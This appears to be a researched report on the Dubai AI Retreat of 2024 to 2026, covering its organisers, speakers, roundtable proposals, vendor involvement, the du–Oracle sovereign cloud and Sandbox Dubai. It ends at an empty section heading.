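# The Dubai AI Retreat: government officials and technology companies on AI adoption, 2024 to 2026

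## Who convenes the retreat and why

The Dubai AI Retreat brings together Dubai government officials and technology executives to discuss how the emirate should use artificial intelligence in its public services and economy. It has been held three times, on 11 June 2024, 21 April 2025 and 18 November 2026. The guests are heads of government departments, AI specialists, investors, founders, and staff of large suppliers such as Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia. Anyone interested could register online for the first retreat, which drew more than 1,000 people according to The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The second was by invitation only, according to the organisers' page, *Join Us at the AI Retreat* (Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, 2025). *Dubai asks what happens the day after AI becomes normal* (Pereira, 2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, called the third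 a closed-door session.

Most of what outsiders know about the retreat comes from the Dubai Media Office, the press service of the emirate's government. Newspapers mainly add what speakers said on stage.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler and government. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is both ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the federation. His son Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince, chairs the Executive Council that runs Dubai's government, and by November 2024 he was also a federal deputy prime minister and the minister of defence. As the retreat's patron, he announces it, attends it and issues instructions there.

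### The organisers

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), which promotes the use of AI in the emirate's government, organised the first two retreats. It operates under the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), Dubai's government body for foresight and technology programmes. Its federal partner in 2024 was the National Programme for Artificial Intelligence, according to Dubai Media Office's *AI Retreat 2024 Begins Tomorrow* (2024). The page for 2025 lists DCAI as the only host. By 2026 the retreat had become one of the events in Dubai Future Week, which DFF runs.

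The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) grew out of the Museum of the Future, which Law No. 19 of 2015 provided for. Gulf News (2015) reported that a separate decree made Sheikh Hamdan chairman of the museum's board. The National reported in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid renames Dubai Foundation of the Future* that a further law renamed the museum's foundation the Dubai Foundation of the Future. In April 2016 Sheikh Mohammed launched DFF as an "independent research endowment foundation" with an attached fund of AED 1 billion, about $270 million. That description comes from Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid adopts Dubai Future Agenda and launches Dubai Future Foundation* (2016), a notice on the government protocol department's website.

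The foundation is independent only in a loose sense, because its trustees include the heads of departments that the retreat is supposed to persuade. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees* (2025) lists Sheikh Hamdan as chair; Mohammad Al Gergawi, the federal minister of cabinet affairs, as managing director; and Omar Al Olama, the federal minister for AI, as deputy managing director. The other trustees include Saeed Al Tayer, who runs the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, and Aisha Miran, who heads the emirate's education regulator.

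Sheikh Hamdan launched the younger body, DCAI, in June 2023. Middle East AI News' *Dubai appoints 22 Chief AI Officers* (2024) gives a plausible reason: several large departments were already well advanced with AI, but no emirate-wide programme set goals or coordinated them. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, the centre aimed to train 1,000 employees from more than 30 government entities, start dozens of pilot projects and support more than 20 start-ups. The same release lists four bodies that would oversee the centre's work and also work on AI legislation: DFF, the electricity and water authority, the Dubai Media Council and the Dubai Digital Authority.

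Dubai Media Office's later *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai AI Academy during Dubai AI Week* (2025) calls DCAI "an initiative of the Dubai Future Foundation" and omits the other three. It is unclear whether they gave up their role or the press office stopped listing them.

The National Programme for Artificial Intelligence is a federal programme, not a Dubai one. The UAE Government's portal describes it rather vaguely as a compilation of resources on AI and robotics that also sets out the country's initiatives and partnerships. Its most visible link to Dubai is Al Olama, who became the UAE's first AI minister in 2017 and gave the keynote at the first retreat. At the time, he held both a federal post and one in the foundation that oversees the organiser.

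Al Olama's federal post has since grown. In June 2026 the UAE merged its Artificial Intelligence Office, its Data Office and the digital-government arm of its telecoms regulator into a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which he leads, as Ata (2026) reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. The authority reports to the federal cabinet, and its formal duties include keeping federal and local bodies aligned. In 2024, coordination between Dubai and the federation had seemed to depend a good deal on Al Olama's two jobs.

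The federal government held a separate "AI Retreat" in Abu Dhabi in November 2024, on the preliminary day of the UAE Government Annual Meetings. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends ‘AI Retreat’* (2024) reports that Sheikh Mohammed attended part of it and spoke about the federation's AI strategy and workforce, not Dubai's plan.

### The plan the retreat serves

The organisers' stated reasons for meeting are partly practical. The Dubai Media Office's preview of the first retreat promised open discussion between government and companies, with roundtables that would produce immediate results. At the close of that meeting, Sheikh Hamdan said he wanted Dubai to move faster from exploring AI to using it (Dubai Media Office, *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces that AI Retreat will become annual fixture*, 2024).

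The other reason is promotion. Al Olama told the same audience that he wanted the private sector to choose Dubai as the place to invest and build AI. The organisers' 2025 page lists both aims among its objectives, including roundtables to "design immediate solutions" and positioning Dubai as a leading city in AI. These aims can conflict, because a department head who wants to know which systems fail in use needs frank discussion, while officials courting investors have reasons to present the city favourably. Many of the companies attending also sell the services under discussion.

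Both aims come from the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, or DUB.AI, the emirate's annual plan for AI adoption. Sheikh Hamdan launched it on 29 April 2024, six weeks before the first retreat, which was the first event under the plan. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out a first phase with five main measures:

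- a chief AI officer in every Dubai government entity;
- an incubator for AI and "Web3" (blockchain-based) companies;
- an AI Week in schools and universities;
- a commercial licence for AI businesses;
- land for data centres, on a fast track.

Sheikh Hamdan also promised to review the plan every year and add new projects to it. A yearly meeting is an obvious place to discuss what worked and what should come next, though the second and third retreats were nineteen months apart.

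DUB.AI in turn serves D33, Dubai's economic agenda. D33 seeks AED 100 billion a year (about $27 billion) from digital transformation and a 50% rise in productivity, and it aims to make Dubai one of the world's top three urban economies. Nearly every official text about the retreat repeats these targets, but they are loosely defined. The launch release gives no baseline year for the productivity figure and no method for deciding which income counts as coming from digital transformation. The wording also varies. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces AI Retreat 2024 on 11 June* (2024) refers to AED 100 billion for "the new economy". The sum covers digital projects of every kind, and the releases give no figure for how much AI, or the retreat itself, should contribute.

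### The chief AI officers

The first DUB.AI measure to reach the retreat was the chief AI officer, an official responsible for AI in one government entity. The role's forerunners were the AI taskforces that DCAI set up in 30 entities in 2023. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI to establish dedicated taskforces within 30 government entities* describes them as teams of Emirati staff who would support the centre's projects and look into rules for government use of AI. A chief AI officer has the larger job of leading the entity's own AI plans.

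Sheikh Hamdan approved 22 of them in an announcement that Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints 22 Chief AI Officers across government entities* (2024) dates to 9 June 2024, two days before the retreat. The list reaches well beyond the technical departments:

| Field | Entities with a chief AI officer, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Justice and safety | Dubai Police, Public Prosecution, Judicial Council, Civil Defence |
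| Infrastructure | Electricity and Water Authority, Roads and Transport Authority, Dubai Municipality, Civil Aviation Authority |
| Health and welfare | Health Authority, Corporation for Ambulance Services, Community Development Authority, Mohammed Bin Rashid Housing Establishment |
| Economy and finance | Customs, Department of Economy and Tourism, Department of Finance |
| Data and digital services | Digital Dubai Authority, Data and Statistics Establishment |
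| Other | Government Human Resources, Protocol Department, Culture and Arts Authority, Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University, Awqaf Dubai (endowments and minors' trusts) |

The 22 entities are a broad group, but the promise in April was "every government entity". DCAI had found 30 entities for its taskforces a year earlier. The education regulator is not among the 22, although the plan's AI Week for schools made it an obvious candidate.

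According to the launch release for DUB.AI, DCAI was responsible for assessing candidates for the AI officer posts. The National reported that Al Olama told the retreat, "We didn't just take IT professionals and call them AI officers." He said each officer had gone through a rigorous exercise that covered both what the technology can do and its blind spots. Al Olama had helped design the programme, and his claim of rigour is hard to check from outside. The National's report includes no selection criteria or number of rejected candidates, and the official announcement names the entities but not the people.

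Sheikh Hamdan met the 22 officers at the retreat. The federal government later adopted the role too. In September 2024, after the cabinet approved the post, it selected chief AI officers for its ministries and agencies, according to the Dubai Media Office. Most of the later news concerns this federal group. In June 2025, its members were about to begin a two-week course on AI trends, governance and ethics, Global Government Forum reported in *United Arab Emirates launches training programme for chief AI officers* (2025). The course is part of a programme that the federal AI office runs with the University of Birmingham in Dubai. In September 2025, the Dubai Media Office announced that a delegation of 50 chief AI officers from the UAE had visited technology companies in the United States.

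The original 22 officers are harder to trace. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025) reports a meeting in November 2025 with "more than 20" officers, on the sidelines of the federal government's annual gathering in Abu Dhabi. The number and Sheikh Hamdan's remarks about Dubai's ambitions both fit the Dubai group. But the release also describes the role as existing in federal ministries, so the officers may have been federal, or a mixture. It does not credit them with any particular project or saving.

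By 2026 Dubai's training effort had moved on to the wider workforce. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches ‘AI+’ to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce* describes a programme for 50,000 government employees, with DCAI as one of the partners. *خلوة الذكاء الاصطناعي تستعرض منجزات دبي والتوجهات المقبلة* (2026), published by Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper of the state-owned Dubai Media group, names the speakers at that November's retreat. They were the heads of agencies and of DFF, and none appeared as a chief AI officer. Chief AI officers may well be doing useful work inside departments, but there is little public evidence of it.

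### What authority the retreat has

No law or decree appears to establish the retreat or give it any power. This matters because Dubai's ruler uses formal instruments for measures meant to be binding, such as a numbered law for the museum and a numbered decree, due for publication in the official gazette, for DFF's board. The organisers also describe the retreat modestly: the 2024 announcement invited participants to "propose" changes and legislation, and the 2025 page invited them to discuss proposals. The retreat is best understood as a consultative meeting under the crown prince's patronage, whose effect depends on what he and the departments order afterwards.

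At the end of the first retreat, Sheikh Hamdan directed the Dubai government to speed up the initiatives and ideas that participants had discussed. He chairs the Executive Council, so officials who answer to him would find the directive difficult to disobey. But the Dubai Media Office's account of it lists no measures, responsible department or deadline, which makes it difficult to verify whether officials carried it out.

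Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*, reported that Sheikh Hamdan, Dubai's crown prince, used the 2026 retreat to approve a project in which AI agents will handle residents' requests across several departments. The delegates did not vote on it. The crown prince could have approved the project at any time, and the retreat gave him an occasion and an audience for doing so.

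Pereira wrote that officials left with a "homework list" of questions to take back to their teams, and that they aim to bring answers to the next Dubai Future Week. She reported no binding commitments by the departments or the companies.

A proposal from a roundtable could still reach a draft law without any formal step at the retreat, because the bodies that oversee DCAI have a remit to develop AI legislation. But the organisers do not seem to have published minutes or a list of proposals, and without those, outsiders cannot trace a particular idea from a roundtable to a published law.

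## The first retreat, June 2024: agenda and speakers

The first retreat took up most of Tuesday 11 June 2024 and was held at two neighbouring sites. The keynote, two main panels and four roundtables took place at the Museum of the Future. Companies ran workshops and smaller sessions at AREA 2071, an innovation complex in the Emirates Towers. The Dubai Media Office counted 11 workshops, run by Microsoft, Google, IBM, Oracle, Amazon, SAP, Nvidia and DFF, plus eight side sessions. With the keynote, panels and roundtables, the total was 26 events. A post by the same press office, reproduced in Hit 96.7's *AI Retreat to become annual fixture in Dubai* (2024), gave a total of 35 but did not list the other nine.

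Sources disagree on the attendance. The day before the retreat, the Dubai Media Office expected more than 1,000 people. Afterwards it reported over 2,500, including around 50 chief executives of technology companies. The National reported "more than 1,000", and the Arabic newspaper Al Khaleej (2024) gave 1,000. Dubai Future Foundation used both figures. Its *AI Retreat 2024 Hosts Four Intensive Roundtables on AI Integration* (2024) gives some 2,500 participants, while its *Key Insights on AI Entrepreneurship in Dubai Explored During Panel Discussions* (2024) gives more than 1,000. Its press release on the keynote, *AI Retreat*, has the minister welcoming more than 2,500 guests near the top but gives the attendance as more than 1,000 in the last paragraph.

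The smaller figure may come from text that press staff wrote beforehand, because the previews use nearly the same sentence. Or perhaps 1,000 people sat in the museum and the rest went to the workshops. The larger figure is at least plausible for the two sites, since Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed heralds new era for humanity* reports 2,200 people at a DFF assembly on generative AI held there in October 2023. But no newspaper seems to have made its own count, and Gulf News' *AI Retreat to become annual fixture in Dubai* (2024) follows the official account almost word for word.

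### Al Olama's keynote

Al Olama opened the day by presenting the aims of DUB.AI and arguing that AI had already arrived. According to The National, he called it a necessity and no longer a luxury. He pointed out that anyone recording him on a phone, texting or navigating across town was using it.

Al Khaleej gave the fullest account of his evidence, which came mostly from abroad. He said AI in Hong Kong had cut energy use in buildings by 20% and improved traffic flow by 30%. In Britain, he said, sensors on power lines had improved predictive maintenance of the grid by 30% and roughly halved downtime. His medical example was the US National Cancer Institute, where machine learning on images and patient data had supposedly improved the average accuracy of skin cancer diagnosis by 87%. That is possible only if doctors had started out right about half the time, so he or the reporter probably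 meant an accuracy of 87%. The article gives no source for any of these results, and none came from a Dubai department.

He also cited a survey of about 4,000 chief executives, who named AI as the most important sector for the next three years. Their answers show what they expected, not that AI had already benefited them.

He spoke mainly about people when he discussed Dubai. He described the appointment of the chief AI officers and a plan to train a million people in prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for AI models) within three years. The Dubai Future Foundation, in its release, called these trainees "one million proficient engineers", which would be a far more ambitious goal. He cited a ranking by LinkedIn and Stanford University that placed the UAE third in the world for attracting AI talent relative to population, up from eleventh in 2021. The UAE ranked fifteenth for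 AI skills.

The press release took its headline from his closing comparison. He said Dubai began building its infrastructure in 1958, took "185 years until 2023" to make it world-class, and would now plan AI for the next 185 years. The period from 1958 to 2023 is 65 years. Al Khaleej also printed 185, so he may have made the error himself, or both texts may draw on the same press material.

### The founders' panel

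The first panel, on how start-ups grow from Dubai into large international companies, featured Divyank Turakhia, the founder of the advertising company Media.net; Mohamad Ballout of the restaurant business Kitopi; and Martin Avetisyan. The official releases wrongly call Avetisyan the founder of Farfetch, an online luxury fashion retailer. The National (2019) identifies José Neves as the founder. Avetisyan joined Farfetch in 2014 and was its chief growth officer in January 2021, according to a biography reproduced in *Kismet Acquisition Three Corp* (Marvin, 2021). He founded the fashion marketplace iMall, which Farfetch bought in 2015.

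Much of the panel, as Dubai Future Foundation reported it, was praise for the city. The more useful remarks were about how organisations can benefit from AI once they have it. Ballout said the technology was easy to get, but getting value from it was hard and required people who could fit a model to a particular business. Turakhia thought the work had shifted from modifying models to preparing an organisation's own data. Avetisyan advised organisations to start with internal pilots and expected them to rely increasingly on heavily customised systems hosted in-house.

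### The panel on government's role

The second panel discussed how a government should adopt and regulate AI. Its three speakers all worked for AI companies. The moderator, Khalifa Al Qama, directed Dubai Sandbox, a new scheme for testing products under provisional rules. He argued that a government learns to regulate AI by using it, so adopting AI in Dubai's services would inform Dubai's rules.

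Nic Prettejohn worked for Palantir, an American firm that sells data-analysis software to armies, governments and businesses. The Dubai Media Office lists him as head of forward deployed engineering, while Dubai Future Foundation's *AI Retreat* (2024) lists him as head of AI for the UK and Nordics. He argued that AI opens innovation to more people and that governments can help by using it themselves and training their staff. Like Al Olama, he emphasized prompt writing.

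Karim Beguir, chief executive of the AI company InstaDeep, asked for a regulatory framework or sandbox in which developers could combine health data now held in separate systems. He said that a record of each patient's whole "health trajectory" would help researchers find the patterns that precede illness and allow doctors to intervene earlier. He thought Dubai was especially suitable because its residents come from many ethnic backgrounds.

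This has some merit, since a model trained on one population may do badly on another. But many of Dubai's residents are foreigners who spend only part of their lives there, so a complete trajectory would often need records from other countries. Lifelong medical records are also among the most sensitive kinds of data. The published summary of Beguir's remarks leaves out who would hold the records and whether patients would have to consent.

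Rod Solaimani, who handled Middle East policy and partnerships for OpenAI, liked the sandbox for a different reason. He said companies could try ideas in a controlled setting, officials could draft policy from what they saw, and the private sector could then test that policy further. He added that Dubai would contribute a lot if it published the outcomes openly "when no one else is". This is probably the easiest suggestion from the two main panels to check later, because it only requires seeing whether Dubai published the results.

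The National's report gave more space to his forecast. He said that in "a few years' time" each of us would have four or five digital assistants working at the level of someone with a PhD. People had thought this was ten years away. The idea seems to have reflected OpenAI's thinking more than his own hunch, because that September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that everyone could eventually have "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported. As of December 2026, the forecast looks accurate about the assistants' ability but not about how many people would have them. Leading models do expert-level work, and OpenAI offers personal agents that send email and make purchases to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune, but most people do not yet have even one.

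### The four roundtables

The organisers had promised that the roundtables would produce outcomes "on the spot". Dubai Future Foundation published a summary of each roundtable the same day, and these summaries remain the best evidence of what participants proposed. They do not name the participants, attribute any proposal to a person or company, or record disagreement.

**Data regulation and policies.** Government departments hold data that companies cannot use. Participants wanted the private sector to have access to it, provided the government protected national security and the country's competitive advantage. They proposed a data hub where organisations could share and sell data, and an AI innovation centre where residents would help develop tools for the city. They also wanted data to flow more easily across borders.

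Some of this data is valuable. Before the retreat, Mattar Al Tayer, head of the Roads and Transport Authority, described its data platform as one of the largest in the country (Dubai Future Foundation, *Dubai’s Top Business, Government Executives Commit to Driving City’s AI Roadmap*, 2024). His staff use historical records to find traffic patterns and plan roads. A navigation company or a developer of self-driving cars would presumably want the same records. The roundtable also endorsed privacy, but a hub that earns money from data gives its operator a reason to release more of it. The summary contains no rule for deciding which records should stay closed.

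The same group discussed Arabic, which makes up a small share of the online text available for training models. Participants proposed digitising cultural works for developers to train on, and expected this to reduce bias and promote the language. This is a sensible job for a government because public libraries and archives can release material that a company would struggle to collect, though copyright would need to be settled first.

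**Computing and digital infrastructure.** Participants asked for a strategic roadmap for investment in computing power, storage and connectivity. They also wanted regulation that adapts as the technology changes, stronger intellectual property arrangements for start-ups and more attention to AI's environmental effects. The summary has no estimate of how much computing Dubai had or needed, and no figure for electricity, so it is hard to tell what the roadmap would have needed to contain or how far the environmental aim would have limited the investment.

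**Funding and finance.** Participants at the finance table observed that the existing infrastructure mainly served cloud computing and not the specific needs of AI. A city can have plenty of data centres and still be short of computing for AI, because ordinary cloud data centres run many modest tasks, such as websites and databases. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, with much denser power and cooling.

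Their financial proposals were less definite. They wanted public and private funders to agree on goals, members of the public to invest, and AI start-ups to get money faster. They hoped this would create "In-Country Value", a term used in the UAE for spending that stays in the national economy. They also advised hiring from the region and the wider world as well as locally. Letting the public invest would spread the gains if the start-ups succeeded, but most start-ups fail, and the summary does not cover how to protect small investors.

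The last table discussed the **talent ecosystem**, and participants complained that education lagged behind what employers needed. They proposed teaching AI across all school subjects from an early stage and treating skills as "the new currency", which seems to mean giving them more weight relative to formal qualifications. For universities, they recommended shared platforms with industry and knowledge transfer partnerships, in which academics and companies work together on a practical problem. Changing a curriculum takes years, so participants could only make recommendations at the retreat.

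The proposals are reasonable overall and mostly familiar. More seriously, none of them came with a budget, a responsible department or a date.

### What the companies offered officials

The sessions at AREA 2071 were closer to product demonstrations. In IBM's workshop, officials were to summarise documents with a large language model and then evaluate its performance with watsonx.gov, IBM's governance tool. According to the event programme, Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Workshops* (2024), the tool would help agencies use AI transparently and comply with policy. Of all the sessions, this one probably came closest to teaching a skill that every department needs, because a summary can read well and still omit an important fact.

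Microsoft demonstrated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles speech and images as well as text. The suggested uses were contact centres, bots that complete transactions, and searching an organisation's documents. In a session on "smart cities", Google combined its cloud service with Maps and Earth Engine, its system for analysing satellite images, and applied them to sustainability, tourism and residents' well-being. Both sessions were fully booked, as were most of the workshops.

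A few sessions had a narrower audience. One closed workshop introduced generative AI to teams from Dubai's ambulance service who were considering it for operations and decision-making. Oracle's agenda included analysing MRI scans and measuring patients' sentiment. The programme describes what presenters planned to show, but does not include error rates or results from agencies that tried the same thing with their own data.

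### Vendors as advisers

The companies that advised Dubai's officials were fairly open about their commercial interest. In a statement before the event, SAP's managing director for the UAE said the company's AI products "align perfectly with Dubai's ambition". At a side session, Google presented research on AI policy and launched a survey of small businesses, conducted with Dubai's school of government and funded by Google's charitable arm.

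Palantir had a more direct interest, because it already had a major customer in the city when Prettejohn told officials that governments should adopt AI and train their staff. Dubai Holding had been using Palantir's software in its property, hotel and finance businesses since early 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Holding and Palantir launch Aither*. Semafor's *Palantir, Dubai create AI venture to spur digital transformation* (2025) describes Dubai Holding as a conglomerate controlled by Dubai's ruling family. In November 2025 the two companies formed Aither, a joint venture to supply AI to government and business, though Business Recorder's *US AI firm Palantir announces joint venture in Dubai* (2025) noted that they gave few details and no timeline. The companies were working together before the retreat, so there is no reason to think that the panel led to the venture. But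 the official accounts of the panel do not mention the relationship, and knowing about it would have helped listeners judge the advice.

There is a good case for inviting such companies anyway. They know what their systems can do and which rules get in their way, and officials who don't consult them may write rules for products that don't exist. The organisers of one closed session at the retreat planned to interview AI companies one by one about regulatory constraints, then bring them together with regulators to design the process for entering a sandbox. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy, but warn that it can lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves instead of the public.

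Capture can happen without anyone behaving improperly. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-supplied systems in education, describes how agencies short of technical staff come to see buying from a vendor as their only option. The vendor's design choices then become policy in practice. IBM's workshop might have a similar effect, because a department that learns to evaluate AI with a supplier's tool will tend to look for the errors that the tool measures.

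British experience suggests the problem gets worse when a buyer has few alternatives. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interviewee working with local government described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent". Microsoft had won public contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier. Dubai is probably in a stronger position than a British council. It has more money, its departments answer to one leadership and could bargain together, and the retreat put rival suppliers in the same building. The new chief AI officers could also help if they know enough to challenge suppliers' claims.

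Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more critical of the industry. They identified 27 ways in which companies capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, most of them published around the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. One of the most common narratives was that regulation stifles innovation. The study is useful for recognising regulatory capture, but Birhane and colleagues stress that they did not set out to measure how much of it occurs, and they did not examine Dubai.

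Dubai's government already wanted to attract these companies before the retreat, so they had little resistance to overcome. The usual account from Birhane and colleagues, in which industry wears down a regulator, therefore does not fit the retreat well. The more likely danger is that nobody present had a strong reason to object. All six speakers on the main panels were entrepreneurs or worked for companies, and the published accounts name no consumer group, patient representative or independent critic. As a remedy, Birhane and colleagues point to binding rules on contact between government and industry. The organisers do not appear to have published any such rules for the retreat.

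### Ethics and safety

Ethics came up often, usually as a condition of wider adoption. The data roundtable discussed bias, privacy and public trust. The panel on government's role considered a framework for what the Dubai Media Office called the "ethical and safe use" of AI. Two side sessions focused on ethics. One covered ethical adoption in Dubai's government, and in the other Amazon's cloud division gave its own account of how its practices matched Dubai's AI ethics guidance.

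These concerns are mostly about ordinary systems in ordinary use, such as a biased model or a leaked record. The published accounts do not cover risks particular to the most advanced models, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, or escaping their operators' control. They also include no proposal for testing a powerful model before a department connects it to public services. Participants may have raised such matters at the roundtables, for which there was no public transcript.

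In February 2024, Altman had already told Al Olama at the World Governments Summit in Dubai that the world would need "some sort of global system" to regulate AI, and that the UAE was well placed to help set it up, according to Zawya's *Chat GPT transformative for education, Sam Altman tells WGS in Dubai*. Four months later, OpenAI's representative at the Dubai retreat predicted that everyone would have assistants with the abilities of a PhD, and his published remarks on regulation concern the sandbox.

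## What was announced in 2024 and what became of it

The Dubai Media Office reported that departments and companies launched "new initiatives and partnerships" at the first retreat, but it described only one, a cloud computing deal between du and Oracle. That deal has had the clearest result. Dubai Sandbox, the other main item, did not open its AI programme until October 2026.

### du and Oracle

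du is one of the UAE's two telecoms operators. It signed the deal at the retreat, in front of Sheikh Hamdan, and planned to sell cloud and AI services to public bodies, mainly in Dubai and the northern emirates, according to Zawya's *du to launch hyperscale cloud and sovereign AI services*.

Large cloud companies usually rent out computing in data centres they run themselves. With Oracle Alloy, a partner firm houses a complete Oracle cloud in its own data centre, runs it, adds its own services and sells everything under its own brand. Data Center Dynamics' *Du to launch cloud and sovereign AI services for UAE govt* dates Alloy's commercial release to 2022. Oracle supports the system and adds new features as they reach its other clouds (Oracle, 2025). A local operator can therefore offer services on the scale promised in the official account of the retreat, more than 100, without having to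 write them.

Al Khawaldeh (2024) noted in *du partners with Oracle to offer services to retain UAE's AI* that governments increasingly want AI to run on local infrastructure they control. The programme for one panel at the retreat compared control over data and AI models to energy security. If a government keeps its records abroad, foreign courts may have jurisdiction over them, or a political dispute may cut off its access.

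Storing the data in the UAE solves only part of this problem. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can order US companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Having du run the system should help, because Oracle may have less control over the records. How much it helps depends on contract terms that neither company described, and du still relies on Oracle for updates.

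du launched the service, called the National Hypercloud, on 2 July 2025, just over a year after the signing. It seems to have kept the promise of 100 services, although the partners count them differently. du (2025) gave a figure of more than 150, while Oracle gave more than 200 on the same day. du also rents out GPUs, the specialised chips that AI needs. This goes some way towards answering the finance roundtable's complaint that local infrastructure suited ordinary cloud work and not AI. But du did not state how many chips it had.

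Customers came more slowly. In October 2025 du signed an agreement with Dubai Taxi Company, the platform's first major deal since its launch, according to Middle East AI News' *du, Dubai Taxi sign sovereign cloud partnership*. The UAE Cybersecurity Council certified the platform in April 2026. According to du (2026), the certification dealt with a "trust barrier" that had limited government entities' use of cloud services. This suggests that the launch alone had not attracted many of them.

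By July 2026 du had moved the taxi company's core systems to the platform, according to Dubai Taxi Company's *du Marks Major Milestone by Powering UAE’s First Sovereign Cloud Platform* (2026). The release mentions better performance and "significantly reduced" costs, but gives no figures. It also includes a quotation about 5G modems from a manager at the chipmaker MediaTek, apparently left over from another announcement, which suggests that nobody checked the text carefully. Dubai Taxi is a government-linked company, not a department. Departments may well use the platform without publicity, but du's releases on the launch and on the taxi company don't give the number of government customers.

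du soon had competition. In October 2025 Oracle (2025) announced that e& enterprise, part of the UAE's other telecoms group, was selling an Alloy-based service called OneCloud. A department can now choose between two local operators, which should help it on price, but both depend on Oracle. du has since added a second supplier for some customers: in May 2026 it launched a Huawei edition for Chinese companies expanding into the UAE, as W.Media's *Du unveils UAE’s cloud platform purpose-built for Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported.

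The retreat probably did little to bring about the deal between du and Oracle beyond giving them a good place to sign it, since companies usually negotiate contracts like this for months.

### Dubai Sandbox

At the retreat, Dubai Future Foundation presented Dubai Sandbox, now called Sandbox Dubai, as building on Sam Altman's suggestion that Dubai become an open testbed for technology companies.

Altman had been talking about the whole country when he told Al Olama that February that the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI, as Newman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*. He thought it was very hard to get regulation right "in a vacuum" and wanted people to try new technology in a contained setting first. He was also courting investors in the region for a chip venture, so he had a reason to flatter his hosts. Two days later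 Al Olama said he would push for the idea, according to World Governments Summit's *UAE backs Sam Altman idea to turn itself into AI testing ground* (2024).

The UAE already had a similar scheme, RegLab, which the federal government and DFF launched in January 2019. According to the UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*, RegLab rests on a 2018 law that lets the cabinet grant temporary licences for testing new technology, including AI. Altman's remark may have given this existing policy a famous supporter.

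Dubai Future Foundation's *The Sandbox Perspective* (2026) sets out how the Dubai version should work:

1. A company with a working proof of concept applies through a single entry point. It has to show a public benefit, a regulatory obstacle and a plan for the test.
2. Sandbox Dubai asks the relevant regulators to approve a temporary licence. Several may need to agree, because a product can fall under more than one authority.
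3. The company tests the product in real conditions, within limits. Regulators might cap the number of participants, restrict the test to one area or require anonymised data.
4. Regulators study the results, and Sandbox Dubai recommends a change in the rules if one seems necessary.
5. The company leaves the sandbox and, if all went well, sells the product more widely.

The same report includes a Malaysian case that shows the whole cycle. Malaysia required financial firms to check new customers' identities face to face. In 2017 the central bank let several firms, including the money transfer company WorldRemit, try remote checks using documents and biometric data. The bank studied fraud during the trial, let WorldRemit go ahead, and in 2020 issued guidelines allowing remote checks across the financial sector.

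The closed session on sandboxes at the 2024 retreat covered the first part of this process. Comments from companies and regulators there may have influenced the single entry point, but the organisers do not appear to have published an account of the discussion.

Sandbox Dubai began with a remark about AI but was slow to cover the subject. Its first two programmes, in October 2024, covered gig work and property technology (Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation launches Gig Economy and PropTech Sandboxes*). In March 2025, it reached an agreement with an AI centre in Hamburg that invited European AI companies to test their products in Dubai (Dubai Media Office's *Sandbox Dubai strikes first global partnership in MoU with AI Center Hamburg*). That November, DFF opened a call for projects using health data, the field in which Beguir had asked for a sandbox. But in April 2026, DFF's report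 still listed the AI uses as "to be announced".

The AI sandbox opened to applicants on 28 October 2026, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al Ittihad (2026). That was three weeks before the third retreat and 31 months after the launch of Sandbox Dubai, which DFF dates to March 2024. It is too early to expect results.

The older programmes have participants. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation expands Gig Economy Sandbox with four industry giants* names Emirates Airline, Amazon, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, and the school operator GEMS Education. They joined to help develop regulations, and it is unclear whether any has tested a product under a temporary licence. Careem and Amazon depend on drivers and couriers, so they have a direct interest in what those regulations require. DFF's report refers to "live cohorts" but gives no number of companies for Dubai, although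 it gives figures for Britain (166 firms in five years), South Korea (more than 500) and Zurich.

There is also no sign yet that any rule has changed. In April 2026 DFF expected the first regulatory outcomes to "begin to materialise" in the next phase. These could be guidance, new types of licence or formal amendments. The lack of a changed rule so far is not necessarily a failure, since Malaysia needed about three years and Dubai's gig work programme had been running for 18 months.

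The lack of published results is more disappointing. Solaimani had urged Dubai to publish outcomes when nobody else did, but by DFF's own account Zurich already had. Its AI sandbox completed five projects by March 2024 and publicly shared guidance from them. One used drones and AI to detect defects in an airport runway about as accurately as ordinary inspections. DFF's report includes no similar results from a trial in Dubai.

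### Smaller announcements

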